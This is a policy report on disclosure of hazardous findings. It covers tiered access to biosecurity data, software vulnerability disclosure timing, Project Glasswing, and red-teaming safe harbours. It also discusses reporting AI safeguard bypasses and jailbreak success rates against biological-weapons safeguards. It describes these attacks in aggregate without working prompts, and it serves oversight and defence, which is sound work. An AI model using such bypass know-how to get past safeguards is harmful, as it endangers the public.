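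To apply, researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Those without a recognisable institution can explain why they have none. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Anyone who is refused receives the reasons and can dispute them. Successful applicants sign a agreement that is suited to the material they want and includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS adapted the procedure from the way DNA suppliers check their customers. Alexanian said that most people with a reason to see the data should be able to get them.

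The rules allow IBBIS to open a tier to everyone when the risk subsides. Microsoft's account gives no date for this and no way to measure the decline. IBBIS therefore has clear answers to two of the questions that Keim and his co-authors asked about the botulinum data, but only a general answer to the third, which was when the withholding would end. A fixed date for reviewing each tier would help, because a committee that is not required to reconsider a restriction may leave it in place.

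Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Access therefore does not depend on one scientist's willingness to answer emails, as it did with the toxin. But Keim had proposed a holder with no stake in the research, and IBBIS does not quite fit, because Microsoft was behind the study and funds the scheme, and a member of IBBIS's staff helped write the paper. A scientist who suspects an error in the study has to ask IBBIS for the data, and has to appeal to IBBIS if refused. An outside appeal body would remove most of this problem, as it would at GISAID.

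Microsoft described the scheme in October 2025, when it had just opened, and gave no figures for applications or approvals. Those figures would show whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped. IBBIS could publish them, along with applicants' countries, waiting times and reasons for refusal, without revealing anything hazardous.

### What tiered access requires in practice

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a more general procedure, written for software. A tool's owner can let people download it or have them send requests to a copy on a host's computers, a choice that IBBIS did not offer. Checks can be lighter for hosted use because a host can watch for unusual requests and cut off a user, while nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

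| Risk level of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through a host |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To verify that someone is a legitimate user, a checker can confirm their email address and affiliation. When the user also needs a reason for access, the checker might arrange a video call or ask for an identity document, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. For the most dangerous tools, the checker also examines the project itself, for example by reading the grant documents or calling the applicant's colleague.

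Hosted access might suit part of the IBBIS collection. A company with new screening software could submit it, and IBBIS could run it against the variants and return only the detection rate, which would be enough to compare products. But an engineer who wants to know why the software missed a variant would still need to see the sequence.

These checks cost money. Carter and Butchello interviewed six organisations that had tried or considered controlled access. One, which they don't name but whose project closely matches the Microsoft study, expected to spend staff time on every applicant. It also expected legal fees for user agreements and for advice on export controls, which had been one of the obstacles to sharing the H5N1 papers. American national laboratories had the staff, computers and lawyers for such work. But some interviewees doubted that a platform run by the US government would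 suit users in other countries, so foreign scientists may be least willing to trust the institutions best equipped to control access.

A much simpler arrangement may be enough for less hazardous material. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI released a database of 1,196 models without the information on their safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request by email. The Frontier Model Forum has also proposed tiers for reports on AI misuse evaluations.

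### Researchers in poorer countries

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual measures of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A biologist at a young university may have few publications and no large grant, and a committee in another country may never have heard of her employer. Racaniello had objected to the H5N1 redaction on similar grounds.

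If IBBIS refused her request, her country's DNA suppliers could still protect themselves by installing the repaired software, but she could not check the study or use its data to build her own screening tool. Over time, refusals like this could leave a few rich countries developing most screening tools, which would reduce coverage if scientists elsewhere would have thought of different tests.

Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automatic check to judge each application. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. IBBIS's willingness to hear an explanation from someone without an affiliation is a step toward flexibility, although the outcome still depends on how sympathetic the committee is. Some scientists may also choose not to apply. One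 interviewee said they might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

Without figures on refusals, nobody can say how serious the problem is at IBBIS. It is probably fairer to compare the scheme with the December 2024 preprint than with full release, which several of the experts consulted would have opposed. The preprint withheld more from everyone, so by that comparison the scheme has widened access, though unevenly.

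### Suppliers outside the consortium

*From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines* (Shaw, 2025) reports that in December 2025 IBBIS published a map of the DNA synthesis industry with data from more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries. The consortium that received the private warning had just over 40 members in ten countries, so many sellers were outside the group that heard first. The members' share of the world's synthetic DNA production cannot be calculated from these counts, because companies differ greatly in size and the map also covers resellers.

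Suppliers that do not screen orders gain nothing from the repair. Publishing the flaw does not make them more dangerous either, because their customers never had to get an order past any software. Publication most exposes companies that screen with old software and have no one to tell them about the update, because it alerts attackers to a weakness these companies may still have. IBBIS now has a map that could help it find them, and the next team to discover a flaw could use the map to warn more companies before publishing.

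Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by using a machine that makes DNA on site. Diggans notes in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of such machines to check their customers. In 2024 the US government also drew up rules that would limit federal research money to DNA suppliers that screen, and it was rewriting them when the *Science* paper appeared. Machine makers are free to ignore the encouragement, and a funding rule does not affect buyers who have no federal money.

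GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* therefore calls for a law requiring DNA suppliers and the makers of the machines to check both orders and customers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* adds that countries should harmonise their laws. Otherwise an attacker could order from wherever the rules are weakest. Confidential disclosure cannot solve this problem, because it helps only companies that already want to screen.

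It can still work better for those companies than it did in 2023. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) explains that the flaws studied in screening programs tend to appear in several programs at once, often because of changes in biological knowledge or errors in public data that the programs share. Whoever finds a flaw in one product should therefore assume that competing products have it too, and tell their makers. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which grew out of the suppliers' body, has prepared data-sharing agreements for such cases. Its members have since dealt with a second possible flaw, and they are setting up a permanent working group so that the next team won't have to work out from scratch whom to tell.

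## Software vulnerabilities: how long to delay disclosure

Microsoft's team took the idea of repairing first and publishing later from software security, where it is usually called coordinated disclosure. A vulnerability is a fault in a program that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running it. Someone who finds one reports it privately to the program's maker and promises to keep it secret for a set time. The maker writes a patch, users install it, and the finder publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder usually publishes anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

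Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The wait after a patch is necessary because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the update.

A long delay leaves users exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw, while a short one lets all the others learn of it before users have a fix. The right length depends on how much attacks increase after publication, how much publication speeds up fixes, and how often someone else finds the same flaw in the meantime. Most careful studies of these questions are nine to sixteen years old.

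### Attacks after publication

A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability before anyone has made it public. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such attacks in records from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities, then searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before the vulnerability it exploited became public, they counted that as a zero-day attack.

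"Before We Knew It" found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000-fold. In a wider set of vulnerabilities from the same years, exploits for 42 per cent appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

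Secrecy seems to have protected most users while a few chosen targets went undefended for most of a year. The study cannot show how much of the increase disclosure caused, because the spread of attacks may have led to some of the disclosures. Bilge and Dumitras measured the increase by counting different malicious files. Some of these were probably repackaged copies of the same exploit, though the researchers doubted that repackaging could explain the whole increase. They looked only at Windows software and missed attacks through web pages.

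Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited in 2025 before a patch existed. Three more began exploiting it after Microsoft released patches in late July.

### Whether publication speeds repair

In 2010, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang published the main study of software makers' behaviour, using data from the early 2000s. They estimated that public disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the best evidence for having a deadline at all.

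The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses some of their data and shows how hard the effect is to isolate. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, makers took longer to patch public flaws than flaws reported only to them, probably because people tended to report the worst flaws privately and makers fixed those first. The blog's estimate, after adjusting for severity, was that private reporting lengthened the wait for a patch by about 35 per cent on average, and by only 13 per cent for severe flaws.

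But the blog's interpretation of its model appears to be backwards. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so the positive average effect of private reporting would mean patches came sooner. The model also explained little of the variation between flaws. The reanalysis therefore neither confirms the original estimate nor gives a good reason to reject it.

Both analyses compare flaws that were public with flaws that were not, but a deadline works mainly because companies expect publication. A company that expects a flaw to be published on day 90 may finish its patch on day 89, and the flaw would then appear in the data as one repaired privately.

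### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In 2014 a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects internet traffic, within days of each other. If this happened often, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days would be dangerous. Two studies in 2017 produced very different estimates of how often it happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is based on rare access to the records of a private group that develops exploits, which are programs that attack through a vulnerability. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) uses software makers' records to count cases in which a second party reported a flaw the maker already knew about.

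| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | More than 200 exploits, 2002–2016 | More than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| What counted as rediscovery | Someone outside the group found the flaw and made it public | Two different parties reported the same flaw |
| Result | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

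The first version of the Harvard study gave even higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported in July 2017 as 15 to 20 per cent within a year. After feedback, Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and found that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice. Their corrected figures for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points lower.

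The remaining gap is large within a 90-day deadline. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so at least 6 per cent of the Chrome flaws must have had a second finder in that time, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the private group's exploits within three months.

The two studies looked at different kinds of search. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws than researchers who report theirs, and use different techniques. Automated testing tends to find different flaws than a skilled person does by reading the code. People who search a popular browser for flaws to earn rewards, often with similar tools, are more likely to find the same ones.

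Each method also misses some finders. The software makers' records cannot show who would have found a flaw after it was patched, because nobody has a reason to report it again. The private group's records show only when a flaw became public, so they would miss a hostile intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that these records therefore do not quite address the main concern of critics who oppose keeping flaws secret.

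Both estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching, using much weaker tools. If many people now give the same program to similar AI models, rediscovery is probably more common than either study found.

### How quickly attacks came in 2025 and 2026

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that in 2025 attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. In 2018 they began 63 days after the patch, and in 2024 one day before it.

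VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is less alarming. In the first half of 2026, the company, which tracks attacks, identified 495 vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited. Attackers had exploited 23.43 per cent of them by the day they were published, down from 28.93 per cent in 2025. But the median time between publication and known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

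These figures can all be right. A few attacks that start long before a patch can make a mean negative even if most start after it, and the two companies measure time from different events. Both companies also leave out vulnerabilities with no known attacks.

About three-quarters of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data were first attacked after publication. Delaying disclosure can protect users from those attacks if they have installed a patch by the time the flaw is published. Delay does nothing for the other quarter, where only a fast repair helps. Zettl-Schabath and Roy said in their October 2026 talk, *From exclusive to widespread*, that a larger group of opportunistic attackers moves in quickly once a zero-day becomes public, which leaves defenders less time to install the patch.

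### Reporting a flaw across a border

Coordinated disclosure assumes that only the finder, the maker and perhaps a coordination centre know about a flaw before publication. China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, require a company that learns of a flaw in a product it supplies in China to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours, usually long before a patch is ready. The rules also bar anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

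An early case involved Log4j, a small program built into a vast number of other products. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in it to the American foundation that maintains it, as normal practice required. China's industry ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

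The main worry is that the Chinese state could use a flaw for spying before the patch comes out. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule probably explained an increase in zero-day attacks from China, but it inferred this from timing and did not trace any particular report to an attack. American agencies also keep some vulnerabilities secret, after a review that weighs their usefulness against the risk that someone else will find them. That review covers flaws the agencies know about and does not require companies to hand over the reports they receive.

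A foreign researcher who finds a flaw in a Chinese product must therefore choose between leaving its users exposed and sending a report that the state may read within two days. A researcher in China can still tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its product, but cannot ask a foreign coordination centre to warn everyone else affected.

Export controls caused a different problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states, not including China, on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance programs to repressive governments. The wording also covered technology for developing such software, which a detailed vulnerability report can contain. When the United States proposed to adopt the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to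 email a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. The same year, the American company HP withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about taking the results out of Japan.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyberattacks from their export controls on intrusion software technology. The disclosure exemption covers communication intended to get a flaw fixed, if it is with people responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating its repair. The EU rule that the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's H5N1 paper had no such exemption, so it treated sending details to someone who could act on the danger like any other export. A government that controls exports of AI models could write a similar exemption for people who report safeguard bypasses.

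### Project Glasswing: delaying a whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, because it feared the release would help attackers exploit flawed software everywhere. Through Project Glasswing, it first gave access to about 50 organisations that could look for flaws in their own code and repair them. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), an outside comment published on launch day, supported the decision.

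In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder chooses the deadline. For Project Glasswing, the deadline depended on how soon Anthropic's competitors would have comparable models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Large companies can repair their own code quickly, but open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was harder to repair. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the following figures on 22 May.

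| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without a prior check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14 per cent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company noted that most of the 90-day window remained and that it had probably missed some patches. But it admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

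This undermines the reasoning behind a fixed deadline. Ninety days may be plenty of time to fix one flaw but too little for a volunteer who receives fifty reports at once. Extending the deadline, however, becomes riskier as competing models improve, because someone else can find the same flaws more easily. The only way to avoid this choice is to repair flaws faster, and Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support toward doing so.

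Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings of every severity, but by July, according to VulnCheck, these had led to only 126 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and attackers were known to have exploited one. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the evidence so far suggested AI was more likely to help defenders. This evidence is encouraging but early. Most of the flaws were still secret, so attackers had few published details to copy, and an attacker using an unpublished flaw might go unnoticed.

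Access was also uneven. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names eleven outside partners at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All eleven are American. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were poorly represented in the first group. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in these sectors.

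Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners protects the most users per invitation, including users abroad who install the resulting patches. But an attack on a health service in a country of five million would affect far fewer people, and if the service runs locally written software, the partners may never scan that software. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the most advanced tools.

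The confidentiality terms at first also limited what partners could tell outsiders. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed them in May. Anthropic also released Fable 5, a safeguarded version of a later Mythos model. On 12 June, the US government had the company take it down over a reported bypass of its safeguards.

### Legal protection for people who test AI models

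Someone who finds a safeguard bypass cannot always report it safely, because developers' terms of service often forbid the testing needed to find one. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Researchers unsure of the rules sometimes shared their findings only with close contacts, or studied less sensitive problems instead. Longpre and colleagues drew these observations from their own circle, which they acknowledge excludes people who were deterred altogether.

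Under one proposal, developers would make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue testers who follow the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to try not to penalise testers' accounts, to offer an appeal if they are penalised, and to restore access after a mistake. Testers in turn would report flaws promptly and keep hazardous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. An independent body could decide who counts as a genuine researcher, because a company might otherwise favour people who agree with it.

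More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for researchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI widened its existing safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a standard safe harbour for companies to adopt. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne's version builds partly on a US Justice Department policy of not charging researchers who test security in good faith.

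These promises have limits that matter for international work. A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and the American policy does not bind prosecutors in other countries. HackerOne's version covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a tester who finds a bypass in one model needs a competitor's permission before trying it on the competitor's model.

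### Which AI weaknesses can wait for a repair

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against copying disclosure norms from software without checking whether the circumstances are similar. Whether those norms suit AI safeguards depends largely on who can repair the weakness.

Coordinated disclosure suits a weakness in a single model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the tester doesn't need to wait another 45 days for users to install a patch. It is harder to decide when the developer has repaired the weakness, since retraining or an added filter may only reduce how often the attack succeeds. The tester and the developer could agree beforehand on how low the success rate must fall, and the tester could try variations of the attack before publishing.

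When many models share a weakness, every affected developer needs a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about each company's own systems, and the study found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A tester therefore has to find and fill in each developer's form, and the forms ask for 7 to 53 pieces of information. If the tester reports to only one company, that company may fix its model while the others remain vulnerable. Publication would then hurt users of the models whose developers never received a warning.

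Longpre and colleagues propose a single form that produces a standard report and sends it to whichever developers, government agencies and databases the tester selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres where developers could subscribe to reports about their own models, and government agencies could subscribe to reports about a type of harm. Either scheme would save a lot of time. But each extra recipient could leak the report, and it would not be safe to publish until the slowest developer had fixed the flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is partly why their system does not store reports.

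They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations, although some widely used models come from China. It is unclear whether China's 2021 rules on software flaws also cover safeguard bypasses. If they do, a Chinese developer that receives a shared report would have to pass it to the ministry within 48 hours, while developers elsewhere were still working on a repair. Leaving that developer out would avoid this but would also leave its users unprotected. Telling everyone is clearly better if the bypass affects only insults or bad language. If it unlocks help with weapons, a reasonable compromise might be to tell the Chinese developer the type of weakness but not share the working attack, though this could slow the repair.

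A 90-day delay would not make downloaded copies of an open-weight model any less vulnerable. Publishing a bypass may add little for skilled attackers, who can often remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, but it could still help less skilled ones. Delay makes sense if it gives time to strengthen a defence outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, and the release date should then depend on how long that takes.

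The chance of rediscovery also varies with the finding. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many bypasses on social media, and huge numbers of users can try the same chatbot. So for a simple bypass, the higher estimate, from browsers and phones, is probably a better guide than the one from a private group's exploits. An elicitation method that takes a specialist team months to develop may stay secret for longer. Nobody appears to have measured either rate for AI models, although developers could use duplicate reports to do so, as Herr and colleagues did for software.

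Someone who finds a software flaw can also use public catalogues, coordination centres and decades of established practice to work out where to send a report. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that American companies and the government have no established channels for sharing information about biological risks from AI, and much of what the government knows about such threats is classified. A tester who discovers that a model gives dangerous biological help could follow the 90-day convention exactly and still not know who, apart from the developer, should receive the report.

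## Biological misuse tests of AI models: what developers and evaluators publish

A developer that releases a new AI model usually publishes a system card, a long document describing how the company tested the model and what it found. In the section on biological weapons, readers need enough detail to judge whether releasing the model is safe, but some of that detail could help an attacker. A company may also want to keep the same detail from its competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell why it was withheld. Secrecy does the most harm when the company is wrong. Outside laboratories disproved the claim that no antitoxin stopped botulinum toxin H only after they got the withheld material, and an error about an AI model could go uncorrected for just as long.

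### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an American non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety and academic partners. Dozens of virologists helped write its 322 questions. A typical question describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and asks which of several statements about it are true. Researchers usually learn to solve such problems from colleagues and by trial and error, so the answers are hard to find in textbooks.

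A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with five statements has 2^5 = 32 possible answers, so a model guessing at random would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

Virologists set the human standard by answering questions in their own specialities with access to the internet, and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. The comparison is informative because o3 and the experts faced the same kind of question and the same strict scoring. However, the experts' average doesn't measure how often they solve problems in their own laboratories, where they can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

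The 2024 and 2025 model scores below come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on the test. The 2026 score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Who took the test | Model released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | – | 22% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 44% |
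| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2026 | about 54% |

Both companies have since released stronger models, so 54 per cent is probably no longer the record.

A reader can check a little of this without seeing the questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

which for 54 per cent on 322 questions comes to 2.8 percentage points. The six-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be partly luck, whereas the gap between either model and the experts is much too large for that. The conditions of a test also affect the score. SecureBio got its 54 per cent without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out tasks with tools, and another tester with another set-up might get a different number.

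Refusals are a bigger problem because the raw score counts them as wrong answers. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio reported that two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. It therefore compared scores corrected for refusals. This correction is reliable only if the refused questions resemble the others. If a model refuses mainly the most hazardous questions, its corrected score leaves out the ones that matter most.

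Testers can avoid the difficulty if the developer gives them a version of the model that does not refuse requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested both the version that OpenAI expected to release and a "railfree" version without the surrounding filters or trained refusals. Only the developer can safely provide such a version of a hosted model, so outside testers need its cooperation to get the most useful measurement.

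Examples of the Virology Capabilities Test's questions are public, but the full set is private. TakeoverBench quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Keeping the full set private makes sense because the answer key contains expert knowledge that could help an attacker. Published tests also soon end up in the training data for new models, and a high score may then show only that a model has memorised the answers.

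Outsiders therefore cannot check the answer key. This mattered less when models scored 30 per cent. Now that they answer more than half the questions correctly, someone needs to find out whether the remaining errors are in the models' answers or in the key, because virologists can disagree about why an experiment failed. Virologists without access to the test cannot help with this, or judge how closely the questions match the problems that someone making a weapon would face.

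### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that distributes the test, has also proposed rules for reporting results. Its brief sorts information into public, trusted-network and private tiers, and its categories correspond roughly to the five layers of a finding. The brief reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies, which develop the models being tested.

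| Layer | Usual tier | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Public | Not if it confirms a new threat or an exploitable weakness |
| Test design | Outline, participants and limitations public; full method for trusted networks | Methods for public benchmarks can appear in full |
| Test questions | Harmless examples public; private question sets for those who need them to make decisions | Evaluators may sometimes share their own sets with trusted networks |
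| Elicitation method | Trusted networks | General principles and the amount of effort may be public |
| Specific weakness | Private | Wider sharing after a repair or a set time |

The trusted networks include government agencies, other developers, important suppliers and "trusted members of the research community". The Forum does not explain who decides whether a researcher is trusted, or how someone in a country without a major AI company would join. IBBIS had to write an application procedure before it could share the protein data, and the Forum's middle tier would need a similar procedure to work across borders.

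If a company followed the brief exactly, readers would learn which model it tested, the branch of biology, the type of participants, and whether the company considered the risk medium or high. They could see that a study had only ten participants or no comparison group, but not whether the testers had tried hard to bring out the model's ability, because the experts could not agree to put the elicitation method in the public tier.

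The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing how many hours testers spent enhancing the model and what methods they used, such as giving it tools. This seems a good compromise, because readers would learn a lot from finding out that a team spent four hours rather than 400, and the number would give an attacker almost nothing. Preventing misuse is therefore a weak reason for a company to withhold even the number of hours.

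The Forum would allow specific weaknesses to be shared "more widely" once the developer has fixed them "or after a preset amount of time (e.g., 12 months)". Twelve months is about four times the 90 days that software researchers usually allow. A longer wait may be reasonable when the weakness could help someone make a biological weapon and retraining does not reliably remove it. But elsewhere the Forum advises against publishing results that point to an exploitable weakness until it has been fixed, with no time limit. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if "more widely" means to trusted networks, not the public. On that reading, a developer that never fixes a weakness never faces publication, so it lacks the main incentive that a deadline gives a software company.

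The Forum also mixes safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. It keeps some evaluation methods from the public because they contain hazardous knowledge and others because they are "proprietary". Training data stay private for both reasons. Readers cannot tell which reason led a company to put something in a restricted tier, and the company does not have to say.

### Claims that a model cannot help an attacker

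Some experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model does lack it, a description of the tests reveals less that is useful to attackers. Outsiders also need the details to check the claim, since a company may rely on it to release the model with weaker safeguards. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

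This is mostly right, but the first reason assumes that the testers reached the correct answer. If they missed an ability because their elicitation was poor, a full account of what they tried would show an attacker what they did not try. It would also let an outside expert notice the omission, and if the model has not been released yet, the expert can do so before attackers have access to the model.

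Developers have largely stopped making such claims about their best models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had definitive proof of danger. Both decisions were sensible, and the companies accepted safeguards that cost money and annoy legitimate users. The decisions also put the models in the category for which the Forum expects less disclosure.

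Even when a company treats a model as dangerous, it still claims that attackers cannot get past the safeguards. This is also a claim that something can't be done, and it is easy to get wrong for the same reason, which is that testers may not have tried hard enough. The argument for greater openness should therefore apply to tests of safeguards too. Details of a working bypass have to stay private until the developer fixes it, but testers can still report how often the safeguards failed and how much effort went into breaking them.

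### Gray Swan's public tracker

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such failure rates. It covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. For one benchmark, the company tried to get help with biological weapons from 54 models, using known kinds of safeguard bypass, some in a single message and some over a longer conversation. The reported chance that one attempt succeeds was 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

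These success rates are low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would grow with each one, just as the chance of a harmful release grows with the number of holders under the unilateralist's curse. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed about 25 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 47 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. The real chance could be lower, because an attack that fails once may fail every time and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from each failure. A success in the benchmark also does not mean that the answer would have been enough to make a weapon.

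Gray Swan publishes its results and describes its method but keeps the test items private. Its stated reason is to keep them out of training data rather than away from attackers, though publishing a benchmark of attacks that seek help with biological weapons would presumably also be hazardous. Readers cannot repeat the test, but they can compare 54 models that one outside company tested in the same way. Separate system cards rarely allow this comparison because each developer chooses its own tests and conditions.

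The tracker lists the weak models as well as the strong ones. In the company's November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, and a ranking does this by showing attackers which models to try first.

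The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It says evaluators should name a model if the public can already use it, because outside security experts may then help reduce the risk, but it also says they should not publish which model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. Most of the models Gray Swan tests are already public, so both rules can apply to the same model.

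The case for naming them is stronger when the developer runs the model on its own computers. An attacker could discover a 6 per cent failure rate in a few dozen tries, whereas a hospital or ministry choosing a model would probably not test for it. A bad public ranking also embarrasses the developer into improving its safeguards, though for an open-weight model this can only improve the next version.

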